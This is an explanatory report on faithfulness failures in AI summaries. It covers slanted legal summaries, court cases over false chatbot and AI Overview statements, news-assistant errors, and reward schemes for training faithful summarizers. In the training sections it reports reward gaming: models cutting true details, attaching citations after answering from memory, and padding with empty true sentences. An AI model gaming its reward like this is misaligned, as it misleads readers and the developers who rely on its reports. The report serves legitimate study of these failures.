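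The Korean test is small, with 55 judgments per model for each of these two faults. The models also had to answer yes or no immediately, and some of the weakest answered yes to almost everything. That lowers both averages but can't explain the gap for the best model. GPT-5.4 had an *F* score of 0.93 for invented content and 0.53 for omissions across all four tasks in the test, which also cover precedents, legal issues and evidence.

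### Summaries that take a side

A defence lawyer preparing a case may want a summary that leaves things out. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) studied what models omit when told the reader's role. It used 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half from criminal cases and half from private disputes. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarized each judgment four times. For a criminal case, the four summaries were for a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a reader with no stated role.

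The instructions followed Swiss legal duties. For the prosecutor, the models had to consider facts on both sides. For the defence lawyer, they had to summarize the arguments that would help a client in a similar position, give the facts behind those arguments and answer likely objections. Some selection was therefore part of the request.

Cho and colleagues had other models list the relevant facts in each judgment and check which appeared in each summary. The summaries for defence lawyers and for the parties' lawyers in private disputes contained fewer of these facts than the summaries for judges or for readers with no role. In criminal cases, o1's summaries for the defence averaged 670 words, about twice the 337 words of its summaries for readers with no role, so the facts were not missing because the summaries were shorter.

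In a preliminary test, another model compared o1's summaries with neutral ones from a Swiss law blog and scored them from 0 to 10 for bias, based on what they had left out. Summaries for judges averaged about 6.5, for prosecutors 6.6, for defence lawyers 7.0, and for the lawyers in private disputes 7.0 and 7.1. The order is as expected, but the differences are small. Judges are supposed to be impartial, so a score of 6.5 for their summaries also suggests that the scale counted any departure from the blog's choice of points as well as real bias.

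Leaving out facts helps one side only if the missing facts favour the other. To measure this, Cho and colleagues calculated

favourability = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included

from the defence's point of view. Here are the results for criminal cases, as classified by two different models.

| Summary written for | GPT-4o's classification | DeepSeek's classification |
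|---|---|---|
| No role | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| Judge | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Prosecutor | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Defence lawyer | 0.012 | 0.041 |

A score of 0.012 means that the summaries included 1.2 percentage points more of the facts that helped the defence than of those that hurt it. This difference is tiny, and the summaries for readers with no role favoured the defence more than the ones written for defence lawyers did. The scores for facts don't show the strong and consistent pattern that Cho and colleagues describe.

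The results for the court's reasoning fit their account better. By GPT-4o's classification, every kind of summary included more of the reasoning that went against the defence, but the imbalance was 0.093 in the prosecutors' summaries and 0.025 in the defence lawyers'.

Human readers saw a much larger difference. Three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten judgments, five of them criminal. They judged that all of the summaries o1 wrote for defence lawyers favoured the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of those it wrote for prosecutors.

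Five cases are very few, but the results may differ from the fact counts because the readers saw the order of the arguments, the emphasis and the replies to objections, which a count of facts leaves out. A summary can mention nearly as many unfavourable facts as favourable ones and still argue for one side throughout.

That is useful to a lawyer who asked for it, but it could mislead a client who takes the same summary for a neutral account of the law. Cho and colleagues also worry that a model could work out a reader's role from earlier conversations and slant its summaries without being asked. They did not test this. They changed only the instructions, so their results don't show what preference training does.

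### Cases that reached a court

The best-known case of someone losing money is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot's reply, passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

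The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page with the actual policy, which excluded requests made after the journey. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, applied for the refund within the 90 days and did not get it. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, and that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the company's website, and that the airline could not explain why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that a business failed to take reasonable care to give accurate information and a customer suffered a loss by reasonably relying on what the business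 said. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The case is only partly relevant to plain-language versions of legal texts, because the chatbot got the policy wrong while answering a question and hadn't been asked to simplify it. Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it was, so the decision doesn't establish that a language model was involved. But it does reject the defence that the full text was one click away, which any company offering simplified terms might try.

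Two cases from 2026 are closer to summarizing. In the English High Court case *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, the law firm Pinsent Masons asked the court to move an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else and release the practitioner from liability. The judge asked what power the court had to grant that release for liquidations. The firm replied by setting out in italics a paragraph of the insolvency rules that expressly gave the court this power.

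The judge looked up the paragraph and found that it said something entirely different, about who may apply when the person leaving is a company's administrator. The firm then claimed its wording was a "summary conclusion" drawn from other parts of the rule, but the judge could not accept this. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026), the judge saw a serious lack of care rather than deliberate dishonesty.

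The invented paragraph would have been a bad summary even if the firm had presented it as one, because it turned an uncertain argument into a settled rule. The judge noted that people disagree about whether the court can release a liquidator in this way, and the firm's best argument relied on the general phrase "such other order or direction as may be necessary or expedient".

The other case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Zeller reports in *AI Advisory* that on May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements linking two publishers to scams. None of the sources behind the summary made those claims. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* explains that the summary had confused the publishers with other companies.

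As Connor reported for the broadcaster DW, Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court disagreed because the overview was a self-contained statement that gave no sign it might be unreliable. The ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal.

A lawsuit in the United States alleges larger losses. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, says an AI Overview falsely named it as a defendant in a case brought by the state's attorney general. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that the company blames the overview for several lost contracts, including one worth $150,000. Wolf River has not yet proved its allegations.

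All of these disputes involve false statements. It is hard to find court decisions about someone who lost out by relying on a plain-language version of a contract or statute that omitted an exception. The typical entry in Charlotin's database of decisions in which a party relied on material invented by AI is a fake citation. The law is also unsettled in some countries. *When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026) explains that England's traditional rules on misrepresentation are hard to apply to a chatbot because they depend on human intention.

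The shortage of cases is weak evidence that such losses are rare. A business described as a fraud in an AI summary has a strong reason to sue, and anyone can check whether a citation exists. But tenants or policyholders who never learn that an exception applied to them won't know they have anything to complain about, and those who do find out may have lost no more than Moffatt did.

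## News alerts and search summaries cut to a few lines

Many people follow the news by reading one line of each story. A phone alert has room for about a sentence, and a summary that combines several alerts has to fit each one into a few words.

### Apple's notification summaries

Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for the iPhone, in Britain in December 2024. One feature summarizes and groups a user's notifications, NDTV reported that week. One summary read "BBC News: Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of Brian Thompson, an American health insurance executive, but Mangione had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment, according to Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*.

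The feature also shortened a *New York Times* headline about an International Criminal Court arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, to "Netanyahu arrested", as the software blogger Simon Willison (2024) noted. Dropping the word "warrant" made the summary report an arrest that the court had only authorized.

Merging alerts can also confuse who did what, because headlines convey this through word order. If a phone receives "Mayor visits victims of bridge collapse" and "Engineer arrested over bridge collapse", a summary that drops "engineer" to save space could read "Mayor visits bridge victims, arrested". Every word comes from the alerts, so a score based on word overlap would not reveal the error. The Mangione summary may have made a similar error. News about the case involved one man who was shot and another accused of shooting him, but the summary mentions only one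 man.

Besides brevity, the model's small size may have contributed to the error. Willison understood that the summaries came from a model with about 3 billion parameters running on the phone itself. The accurate "Netanyahu arrest warrant" is only one word longer than the false version, so a better model might have avoided the error in almost the same space.

In January 2025, Apple said it would update the feature to "further clarify" which notifications were AI summaries, according to UNB's *Apple to update AI news feature after BBC raises concerns*. Willison wrote that by January 16, *The New York Times* had reported that Apple planned to disable the summaries for news.

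A label warns readers that a summary may be wrong, but it doesn't restore the missing word. Cahyono found a similar limit when testing a one-line instruction meant to deal with gaps in answers to everyday questions. For anxious users who preferred short answers, the instruction cut the share of Gemini's answers with an unannounced critical gap from 54% to 5%, but the share with any critical gap fell only from 68% to 58%. The instruction mostly led the model to add a disclaimer. Readers who take such a warning seriously have to open the article, so the summary saves them no time.

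### Answers to questions about the news

Chatbot answers can be longer than phone alerts, but they can still leave out the words that show who said or did something. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free version of each assistant in late May and early June 2025. The questions came from the broadcasters' audiences, and each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible.

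Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context. They also checked whether each answer separated opinion from fact and whether it added value judgments not in the source. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and a problem of any size in 81%.

Significant sourcing problems, such as a link to a page that did not support the claim, were the most common and appeared in 31% of answers. Gemini accounts for much of that figure, since 72% of its answers had such a problem, compared with 15 to 24% for the other three. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers.

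Some of these errors were not failures to follow a source. Some assistants named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Other errors came from accurate sources that were years out of date.

Altered quotations are a more direct example of AI models distorting text. Of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often.

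Sharon Graham, the head of the British union Unite, objected to "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation" for refuse collectors in Birmingham. Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation". The quotation marks attribute words to Graham that the source does not contain. Without them, the wording might pass as a paraphrase, although compensation is only one way to mitigate a pay cut.

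Another of Perplexity's changes affected the meaning more. The European Parliament had said of Türkiye that the criteria for joining the European Union "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity quoted it as saying that they "remain unmet". This turned a refusal to relax the criteria into a statement that Türkiye had failed to meet them.

ChatGPT reproduced another quotation accurately but attributed it to the wrong person. It said President Zelensky had called a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although its source correctly attributed the remark to Ukraine's economy minister. Gemini similarly shifted the legal duty in a British law on disposable vapes from the shop to the customer. It wrote that buying the vapes would become illegal, when the law would ban selling and supplying them.

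Journalists found a significant lack of context in 14% of answers. This criterion comes closest to measuring misleading omission, because the journalists judged whether an answer was complete enough not to mislead a reader without expert knowledge. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini answered with a string of claims and quotations that the evaluator described as having "zero context, nothing".

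Gemini had taken some of the quotations from a satirical radio segment without labeling it as satire, so the answer also presented jokes and opinions as fact. Words such as "according to a satirical program" help readers judge how much to trust what follows, though they can look like clutter in a short answer.

The BBC's own results suggest that assistants had improved since an earlier round in December 2024:

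| Significant problem | BBC, first round | BBC, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion not distinguished from fact | 12% | 3% |

The comparison is rough because the first round had 362 answers and the second had 237, and the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first. The raters also worked for broadcasters whose reporting the assistants were using, and the EBU was calling for action against AI developers. The examples are easy to verify, but other readers might disagree about which problems are minor and which are significant.

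Developers have since replaced the models studied, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions individual broadcasters added. Several broadcasters complained that the assistants sounded confident even when the facts were unclear. The EBU cites OpenAI research suggesting that this happens because training and tests reward a model for guessing rather than admitting uncertainty. If so, some of the overconfidence comes from how developers score answers rather than from readers' preference for a confident tone.

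### Google's AI Overviews

Google Search users see AI Overviews without choosing to use a chatbot. The Munich ruling concerned one false Overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examines how often Overviews make claims that their sources don't support, using 55,393 trending searches entered between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google returned an Overview for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions.

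Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the Overviews into individual claims and compare each one with the full text of the cited pages, which produced 98,020 verdicts. The examples also come from Xu and colleagues.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for *Sinners*. |
| Supported only in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. (A page gave that time for 2025.) |
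| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. (One page said 2023.) |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. (It loops around the Moon without entering orbit.) |
| Not in any cited page | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026. |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. Xu and colleagues label the last row "omitted" and call omission the main kind of failure, but they mean that the cited pages omit the claim, which counts as an addition in this report. They did not check whether Overviews dropped exceptions or limits that the pages contained, so the true rate of unfaithful Overviews could be higher.

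The 11% figure may also be too high. Xu and colleagues did not read cited pages on social media and video sites, which might have supported some of the claims. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also distorted the figure, because forecasts had often changed by the time the researchers downloaded the cited pages.

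The claim about when the 2026 Oscars would end counts as supported even though it goes beyond its sources. A stricter standard that counted that whole row as unsupported would raise the total rate of unsupported claims to 15.4%. The model's individual verdicts seem sound, since human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 they rechecked. The larger uncertainties are which pages the researchers could read and how closely a claim has to match them.

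An Overview contains about 13 claims on average, so although about one in nine claims was unsupported, some 58% of the Overviews that the researchers could check contained at least one. This figure can't be compared directly with the EBU's 45%, which counts only problems that journalists considered significant. Overviews about health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%.

Better sources may not solve the problem, because Xu and colleagues found little connection between the credibility of the cited sites and the accuracy of the claims. Readers who never open the sources are also less likely to notice an error. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

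### What a wrong summary does to its reader

Someone who has seen an event should be harder to mislead about it than someone who has only a summary. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested this with a short animation of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Participants watched one of two 25-second clips. The car approached a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other.
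2. One to two days later, they read a summary of the clip. Some summaries named the correct sign and others named the wrong one.
3. They then answered 12 questions about the clip, each with two possible answers. One question asked which sign they had seen.

The analysis included 328 people. Among those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. People who had forgotten the sign would have guessed correctly about half the time, so the misleading summary led some people to choose the wrong sign. Participants did remember other parts of the clip, since 96.6% knew whether it took place by day or at night.

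The researchers edited the misleading summaries to name the wrong sign, so the experiment measures how a plausible error affects a reader, not how often models make one. The effect also occurs without AI. In 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues misled people about the same two signs after showing them slides of an accident. In those experiments, misleading information had a larger effect when people received it just before the memory test than when they received it immediately after the event. Participants in the 2026 experiment read the summary just before the test, so a wrong summary that arrives minutes after an event might do less damage.

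Knowing that an AI wrote the summary may not protect a reader, which is another reason to doubt that labels on news alerts are enough. A Russian account of the experiment, Khusainov's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026), reports that the effect persisted whether people believed a human or an AI had written the text.

The experiment also weakens the case for relying on a witness to correct an AI draft. Police officers in several American states use software that drafts reports from body-camera audio, and doctors check AI scribes' notes against their memory of the consultation. The draft could alter the memory the officer or doctor would use to check it. The experiment did not involve either group, who usually know more about what happened than someone who has watched a 25-second clip.

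An earlier experiment used written articles, which are closer to news. According to PsyPost, 180 people each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an honest or deliberately misleading summary by GPT-4o, others discussed the article with the model, and a control group did neither. People who received misleading summaries or chats remembered less of the true information in the article and were less confident about what they remembered, according to Deccan Herald. So a misleading summary can also weaken readers' memory of facts it doesn't contradict.

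Summaries can change decisions as well as memories. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people said they would buy a product in 52% of cases after reading the original reviews and 84% after reading AI summaries of them. The researchers attribute such effects to changes in framing, but a short text may also persuade people because it is easier to read, even if it keeps the reviewers' complaints. Lee and colleagues found that summaries also changed models' judgments of companies.

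Separately from the memory test, Sim, Eiger and Kohno had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarize each of the two clips five times. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, and one said that the pedestrian had not entered the road. The memory question was about the road sign, so the experiment does not show how leaving the collision out of a summary affects people's memory of it.

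Brevity does not explain this omission, because the prompt specified a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, which is ample for a 25-second clip with one main event. The models included other details instead, and 60% of the summaries added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles or pedestrians. The models may have failed to recognize the collision in the video, a problem that does not arise when the source describes the collision in text.

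Another test of video summaries found far fewer omissions. For *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025), raters compared summaries of 120 videos with the videos themselves. They judged that 64.2% of the summaries included every legally relevant event and 55% had no factual errors.

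## Training models to be readable and faithful at once

Prompts, highlights and checks leave the model unchanged. Developers can also change the model by including faithfulness in the training reward. For OpenAI's 2020 summarizers, the reward came from a model that predicted which summaries people would choose, but a reward can also come from a program that compares each summary with its source.

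### An entailment model as the reward

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) tried this with T5, a family of Google models now long outdated. It used XSum, a collection of 200,000 BBC articles whose opening sentences serve as summaries. Reporters often put details in the opening sentence that they don't repeat. Maynez and colleagues had found that the rest of the article supports only about a fifth of these sentences, so a model trained to imitate them also learns to add unsupported details.

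Roit and colleagues started with a model trained in this way and continued with reinforcement learning. The model wrote a summary *y* of an article *x*, and an entailment model estimated the probability *P* that the summary follows from the article. Over a whole summary, the reward was

*R*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − α) log *P* + α log[ π_start(*y* | *x*) / π_new(*y* | *x*) ]

The second term is the same kind of penalty that OpenAI used to keep its summarizers close to the starting model, and α sets its weight. If training worked perfectly, it would multiply each summary's starting probability by *P* raised to the power (1 − α)/α, apart from a constant factor. If two summaries were equally likely at the start, one with *P* = 0.95 and the other with *P* = 0.5, the first would end up about 320 times as likely as the second with α = 0.1, but only about 13 times as likely with α = 0.2.

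The table shows both settings for the largest model, which had 11 billion parameters. Three people judged each of 100 summaries, answering "no" to a question if they saw even a slight fault.

| | Before | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the entailment model | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Captures the important information | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
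| Concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Comprehensible | 99.0% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

With the lighter penalty, the share of summaries that people considered faithful doubled. The summaries became 18% shorter and stayed just as easy to understand. But each summary was a single sentence about a news story, so the result is only weak evidence about long documents for patients.

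Roit and colleagues also scored summaries of Reddit posts that OpenAI had released from its preference-trained model. The entailment model rated 94.6% of them as supported by the source, compared with 94.1% for a supervised T5 model and 99.4% for T5 after entailment training. The last figure overstates the method's benefit, because the same entailment model had supplied the reward. On a separate question-based measure, the three models scored 74.2, 74.3 and 77.6, respectively. OpenAI's summaries were therefore about as faithful as the supervised model's, although the two began as different models. They differed more clearly in length, averaging 37 tokens for OpenAI's model and 28 for the supervised one.

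### Avoiding errors by writing less

Rewarding a model for making claims the source supports also encourages it to leave things out. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A summary with three claims then has a 73% chance of being fully supported, while a summary with one claim has a 90% chance. Cutting two claims raises the expected reward even if both were true. A sentence copied from the source is even more likely to be supported.

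The 11-billion-parameter model copied little from the article. The share of its words that also appeared there rose from 69% to 75%, and the copied passages remained short. A model with 770 million parameters also kept its summaries close to their original length. The smallest model, with 220 million, cut its summaries to half the length of the reference summaries. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model more reliably assigns a low probability to uninformative summaries, which makes the penalty for drifting more effective.

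Even the largest summarization model left out details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose rating by the entailment model had changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27, the summarization model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something vaguer. An early summary said that Afghan forces had "repelled an advance" by the Taliban on the city of Kunduz. A later one said only that they had been battling insurgents there, without giving the outcome.

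In another case, two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy died at a water park. The later summary mentioned the arrests but not the suspected crime, and the entailment model accepted it. Some of these cuts removed invented details, as the training intended, but the reward is the same when the missing detail was true.

### Errors that the reward does not detect

The entailment model accepted 94.7% of the final summaries, but people accepted 56.6%. Most raters found 39 of the 100 summaries unsupported, and in 28 of these the fault was a small addition, such as a name, number or job title. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without saying what he did, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The entailment model accepted most such additions, perhaps because it had learned the same facts elsewhere and did not check whether the article contained them.

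Training can't correct errors that the reward does not detect, as Roit and colleagues acknowledge. Over-optimizing the reward could even make these errors more common, as in OpenAI's experiment. That had not happened in Roit and colleagues' study, since the human ratings for support were still rising at the lightest penalty. A better entailment model would provide a better reward, and entailment models have improved since 2023.

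### Adding readability to the reward

This reward does not make text easier to read, so a developer who wants text for patients or language learners has to add something that does. Readability alone is a poor target. *RepQA* (2025) compared ways of making models' answers to patients' questions more readable. Training for readability substantially improved readability scores but often made the answers less accurate, because the models oversimplified. This is direct evidence that training for one part of helpfulness can reduce accuracy, although the study concerned the accuracy of answers and not faithfulness to a source text.

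The choice of readability measure matters too. Ayadi and colleagues point out that formulas based on syllables can rate "ptosis", the medical term for a drooping eyelid, as easier than "congratulations". A model rewarded by such a formula would have no reason to explain the term. *Right at My Level* (2026), which trains models to simplify texts for language learners, uses vocabulary lists instead. Its first reward is

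vocabulary reward = share of content words at or below the learner's level in the new text − the same share in the original

If 60% of the content words in the original suit the learner and 90% of those in the new text do, the reward is 0.3. Deleting a difficult clause raises this reward as effectively as explaining it. The method therefore adds a reward for preserving meaning, which it calculates with an entailment model, and another for coherence.

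Training needs a single reward number, so developers usually add several rewards together with weights they choose by hand. Fu, Xiong and Dong (2022), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization*, instead learned the weights from human-written summaries of news articles. The share of phrases that did not appear in the article was 78% in the human summaries, 59% in those from the model with learned weights, and 26% in those from a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The learned weights also brought the length closer to that of the human summaries. Learning weights from human summaries makes a model's cuts resemble human cuts, including any that removed an exception.

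### Why a weighted sum can reward an unfaithful text

A leaflet for doctors might say: "The recommended dosage is one tablet daily with food. Patients with renal impairment should receive half a tablet and undergo monthly blood tests." A model writes two drafts for patients. Suppose that readability and support each run from 0 to 1, and that the developer cares slightly more about readability:

reward = 0.6 × readability + 0.4 × support

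The readability scores below are made up. Support is the share of a draft's claims that the leaflet backs up.

| Draft | Readability | Support | Weighted sum | Readability, if support is at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet daily. It is safe for everyone. | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Take one tablet daily with food. If you have kidney disease, take half a tablet and have a blood test every month. | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

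The first draft has the higher weighted sum, even though it contains a dangerous, made-up assurance. With these weights, a gain of 0.10 in readability offsets a loss of 0.15 in support. The developer could reverse the order in this example by lowering the weight on readability below about 0.53. But in another pair of drafts with a wider gap in readability, the less supported draft could still score higher.

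The last column instead sets a minimum support score of 0.95. Drafts below it score zero, however readable they are, and the rest are compared on readability.

Developers can also postpone the choice by treating the aims as separate goals, which is called multi-objective optimization. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Large Language Model Summaries for Clinical Text Narratives* (Verma, Darlan and Mallipeddi, 2026) applies it to clinical summaries. A common method discards any option that another option beats on one aim and at least equals on the rest.

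Ayadi and colleagues' results for different prompts show how this works. With a friendly prompt, 26.4% of GPT-4o's claims lacked support and the text had a reading grade of 7.4. Adding rules changed these figures to 18.6% and 9.9, and adding both rules and definitions changed them to 15.2% and 10.3. All three prompts remain reasonable options, because each gain in support made the text harder to read. For Phi-4-mini, the third prompt can be ruled out, because its results (22.0% and grade 12.3) were slightly worse on both measures than those with rules alone (21.2% and grade 12.2). Choosing a prompt for GPT-4o still requires deciding whether about 11 fewer unsupported claims per hundred justify making the text about three grades harder.

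### Choosing among several drafts

The same scores can also be useful without further training. The model writes several drafts, and a program uses the scores to pick the best one for the user. Condrey's contest entry, for example, produced several candidate simplifications of each text.

This method helps most when a model gets something right only some of the time. If each draft has a 30% chance of keeping the exception for kidney disease, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight independent drafts keeps it. Writing eight drafts takes about eight times as much computing for each text, and the model is still just as likely to drop the exception in any one draft. The choice of draft also depends entirely on the score. If the program measures only support and readability, it may well reject the one draft with the exception because that draft is longer.

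### Rewarding correct answers

Two studies from 2026 show the effects of rewarding a model for its result but not for the support behind it. Both studied question answering, not summarization or simplification, so they apply here only by analogy.

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. The model searched guidelines, drug information and research abstracts, wrote a short summary of the evidence with citations, and then answered. They first trained it to imitate examples in which the citations supported the claims, then used reinforcement learning with several versions of the reward.

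| Training | Correct answers | Claims without support from their citations | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Full reward without the minimum | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Rewarding the model only for correct answers improved its answers but made its evidence much worse. It had apparently learned to answer from memory and attach citations afterwards. When Chen and colleagues replaced the documents this model found with irrelevant ones, its accuracy fell by only 5 points. The model trained with the full reward lost 17 points, so it was relying on the documents far more.

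Averaging the ratings hid a drop in support. The average across correctness, relevance, consistency, support and overclaiming rose from 3.42 out of 5 after imitation to 3.65 after training on correct answers, while support fell from 3.25 to 2.82.

The full reward was

*R* = *A* × *g* + λ₁*V* + λ₂*F* + λ₃*C*

*A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum, *g*, is 1 if the cited documents sufficiently support every claim and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer with one invented claim earns nothing for being correct. *F* rewards stronger support, *V* rewards relevant searches, and *C* discourages excessive searching.

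Each claim must meet the minimum separately, because an average would let 19 well-supported claims make up for one invented dose. The weakness of a minimum is that when every attempt fails it, no attempt earns credit for a correct answer, so the model has less to learn from. Starting with a model that already passes fairly often, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

Adding the faithfulness terms to the reward did not reduce accuracy. On a separate test of medical consultations, the more faithful model, trained with the full reward, scored 62.8 out of 100 for communication, compared with 55.1 for the model rewarded only for correct answers. That rating does not measure reading level. The system also took about 8 seconds longer per question.

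*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies small models that write out their reasoning before answering a question about a passage. The table shows the share of answers that the passage supported, as judged by another model. FaithRL is the paper's method.

| Model | Before | Reward for correct answers only | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
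| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |

Rewarding models only for correct answers clearly lowered faithfulness in one model, made little difference in another and raised it in the third, the DeepSeek model. Its answers became more faithful, but its written reasoning became less so.

FaithRL checks the reasoning one sentence at a time. When the answer is correct, a sentence that the passage supports earns 1 point and an unsupported sentence loses 1. It also cuts the reasoning off at the first unsupported sentence and has the model write a new continuation from there, which produces a good and a bad version to compare in training. Without this second step, the DeepSeek model's faithfulness was 67.2%, hardly better than before training.

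The models soon learned to earn points with sentences that were true but added nothing, so Nie and colleagues penalized sentences that repeated an earlier one. A summarizer could likewise earn points by filling a leaflet with safe statements such as "this medicine is a tablet". With FaithRL, Qwen3-1.7B generated about an eighth as much text during training as it did when rewarded only for correct answers.

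In both studies, the researchers started from the same model and changed the reward, so the results are better evidence about cause than comparisons between different companies' models. But both studies rewarded models for correct answers, not for pleasing readers.

### Rewarding the facts that are kept

The entailment reward, the minimum in *MedAgent-R1* and the sentence checks in FaithRL all apply only to what the model wrote, so none penalizes a missing exception. Here are three drafts of the leaflet, again with made-up readability scores. The original leaflet supports every claim in all three drafts, so each one meets the minimum for support.

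| Draft | Readability | Reward with a minimum for support | Both doses also required | All four facts also required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet daily with food. | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Take one tablet daily, or half a tablet if you have kidney disease. | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Take one tablet daily with food. If you have kidney disease, take half a tablet and have a blood test every month. | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

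If the only minimum is for support, training would favor the draft that leads patients with kidney disease to take a double dose. Requiring drafts to include both doses rules that one out, but requiring all four facts leaves only the longest draft, which is also the hardest to read. The result depends on which facts the developer requires, and a doctor might well insist on the blood test.

Calculating such a reward requires a list of the important facts in each source, like the lists Fox and colleagues used to check clinical notes. The reward does not protect facts missing from the list. A reversed entailment check, like the one Trienes and colleagues used, does not require such a list, but it would also penalize harmless cuts.

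Rewarding a model for keeping facts also encourages it to copy too much. A copy of the whole leaflet keeps every fact and makes no unsupported claims, so the reward for readability has to stay in place to discourage copying. Even then, the model's text will probably be longer than that of a model trained on support and readability alone.

*MedAgent-R1* offers slight evidence that the loss of information may be smaller than it seems. Its score for evidence completeness, which measures how well the model's claims match a list that physicians prepared, rose from 58.7 to 82.6 even though no part of the reward used that list. Some of the increase may come from fewer wrong claims, because those also affect the score. Chen and colleagues also warn that their check may miss omitted caveats.

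### Learning from experts' simplifications

Another approach trains a model to imitate good simplifications instead of using rewards. Chang and colleagues trained ten models this way, using the plain-language contest's collection of medical abstracts that experts had rewritten for the public. The table shows three of the models before and after training. Another model judged the completeness and simplicity of their output.

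| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 27B | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 73.6 → 88.8 | 71.3 → 86.2 | 81.1 → 75.0 |
| Completeness | 8.7 → 9.5 | 8.6 → 9.4 | 8.7 → 8.9 |
| Simplicity | 8.8 → 8.7 | 8.9 → 8.7 | 8.9 → 8.9 |
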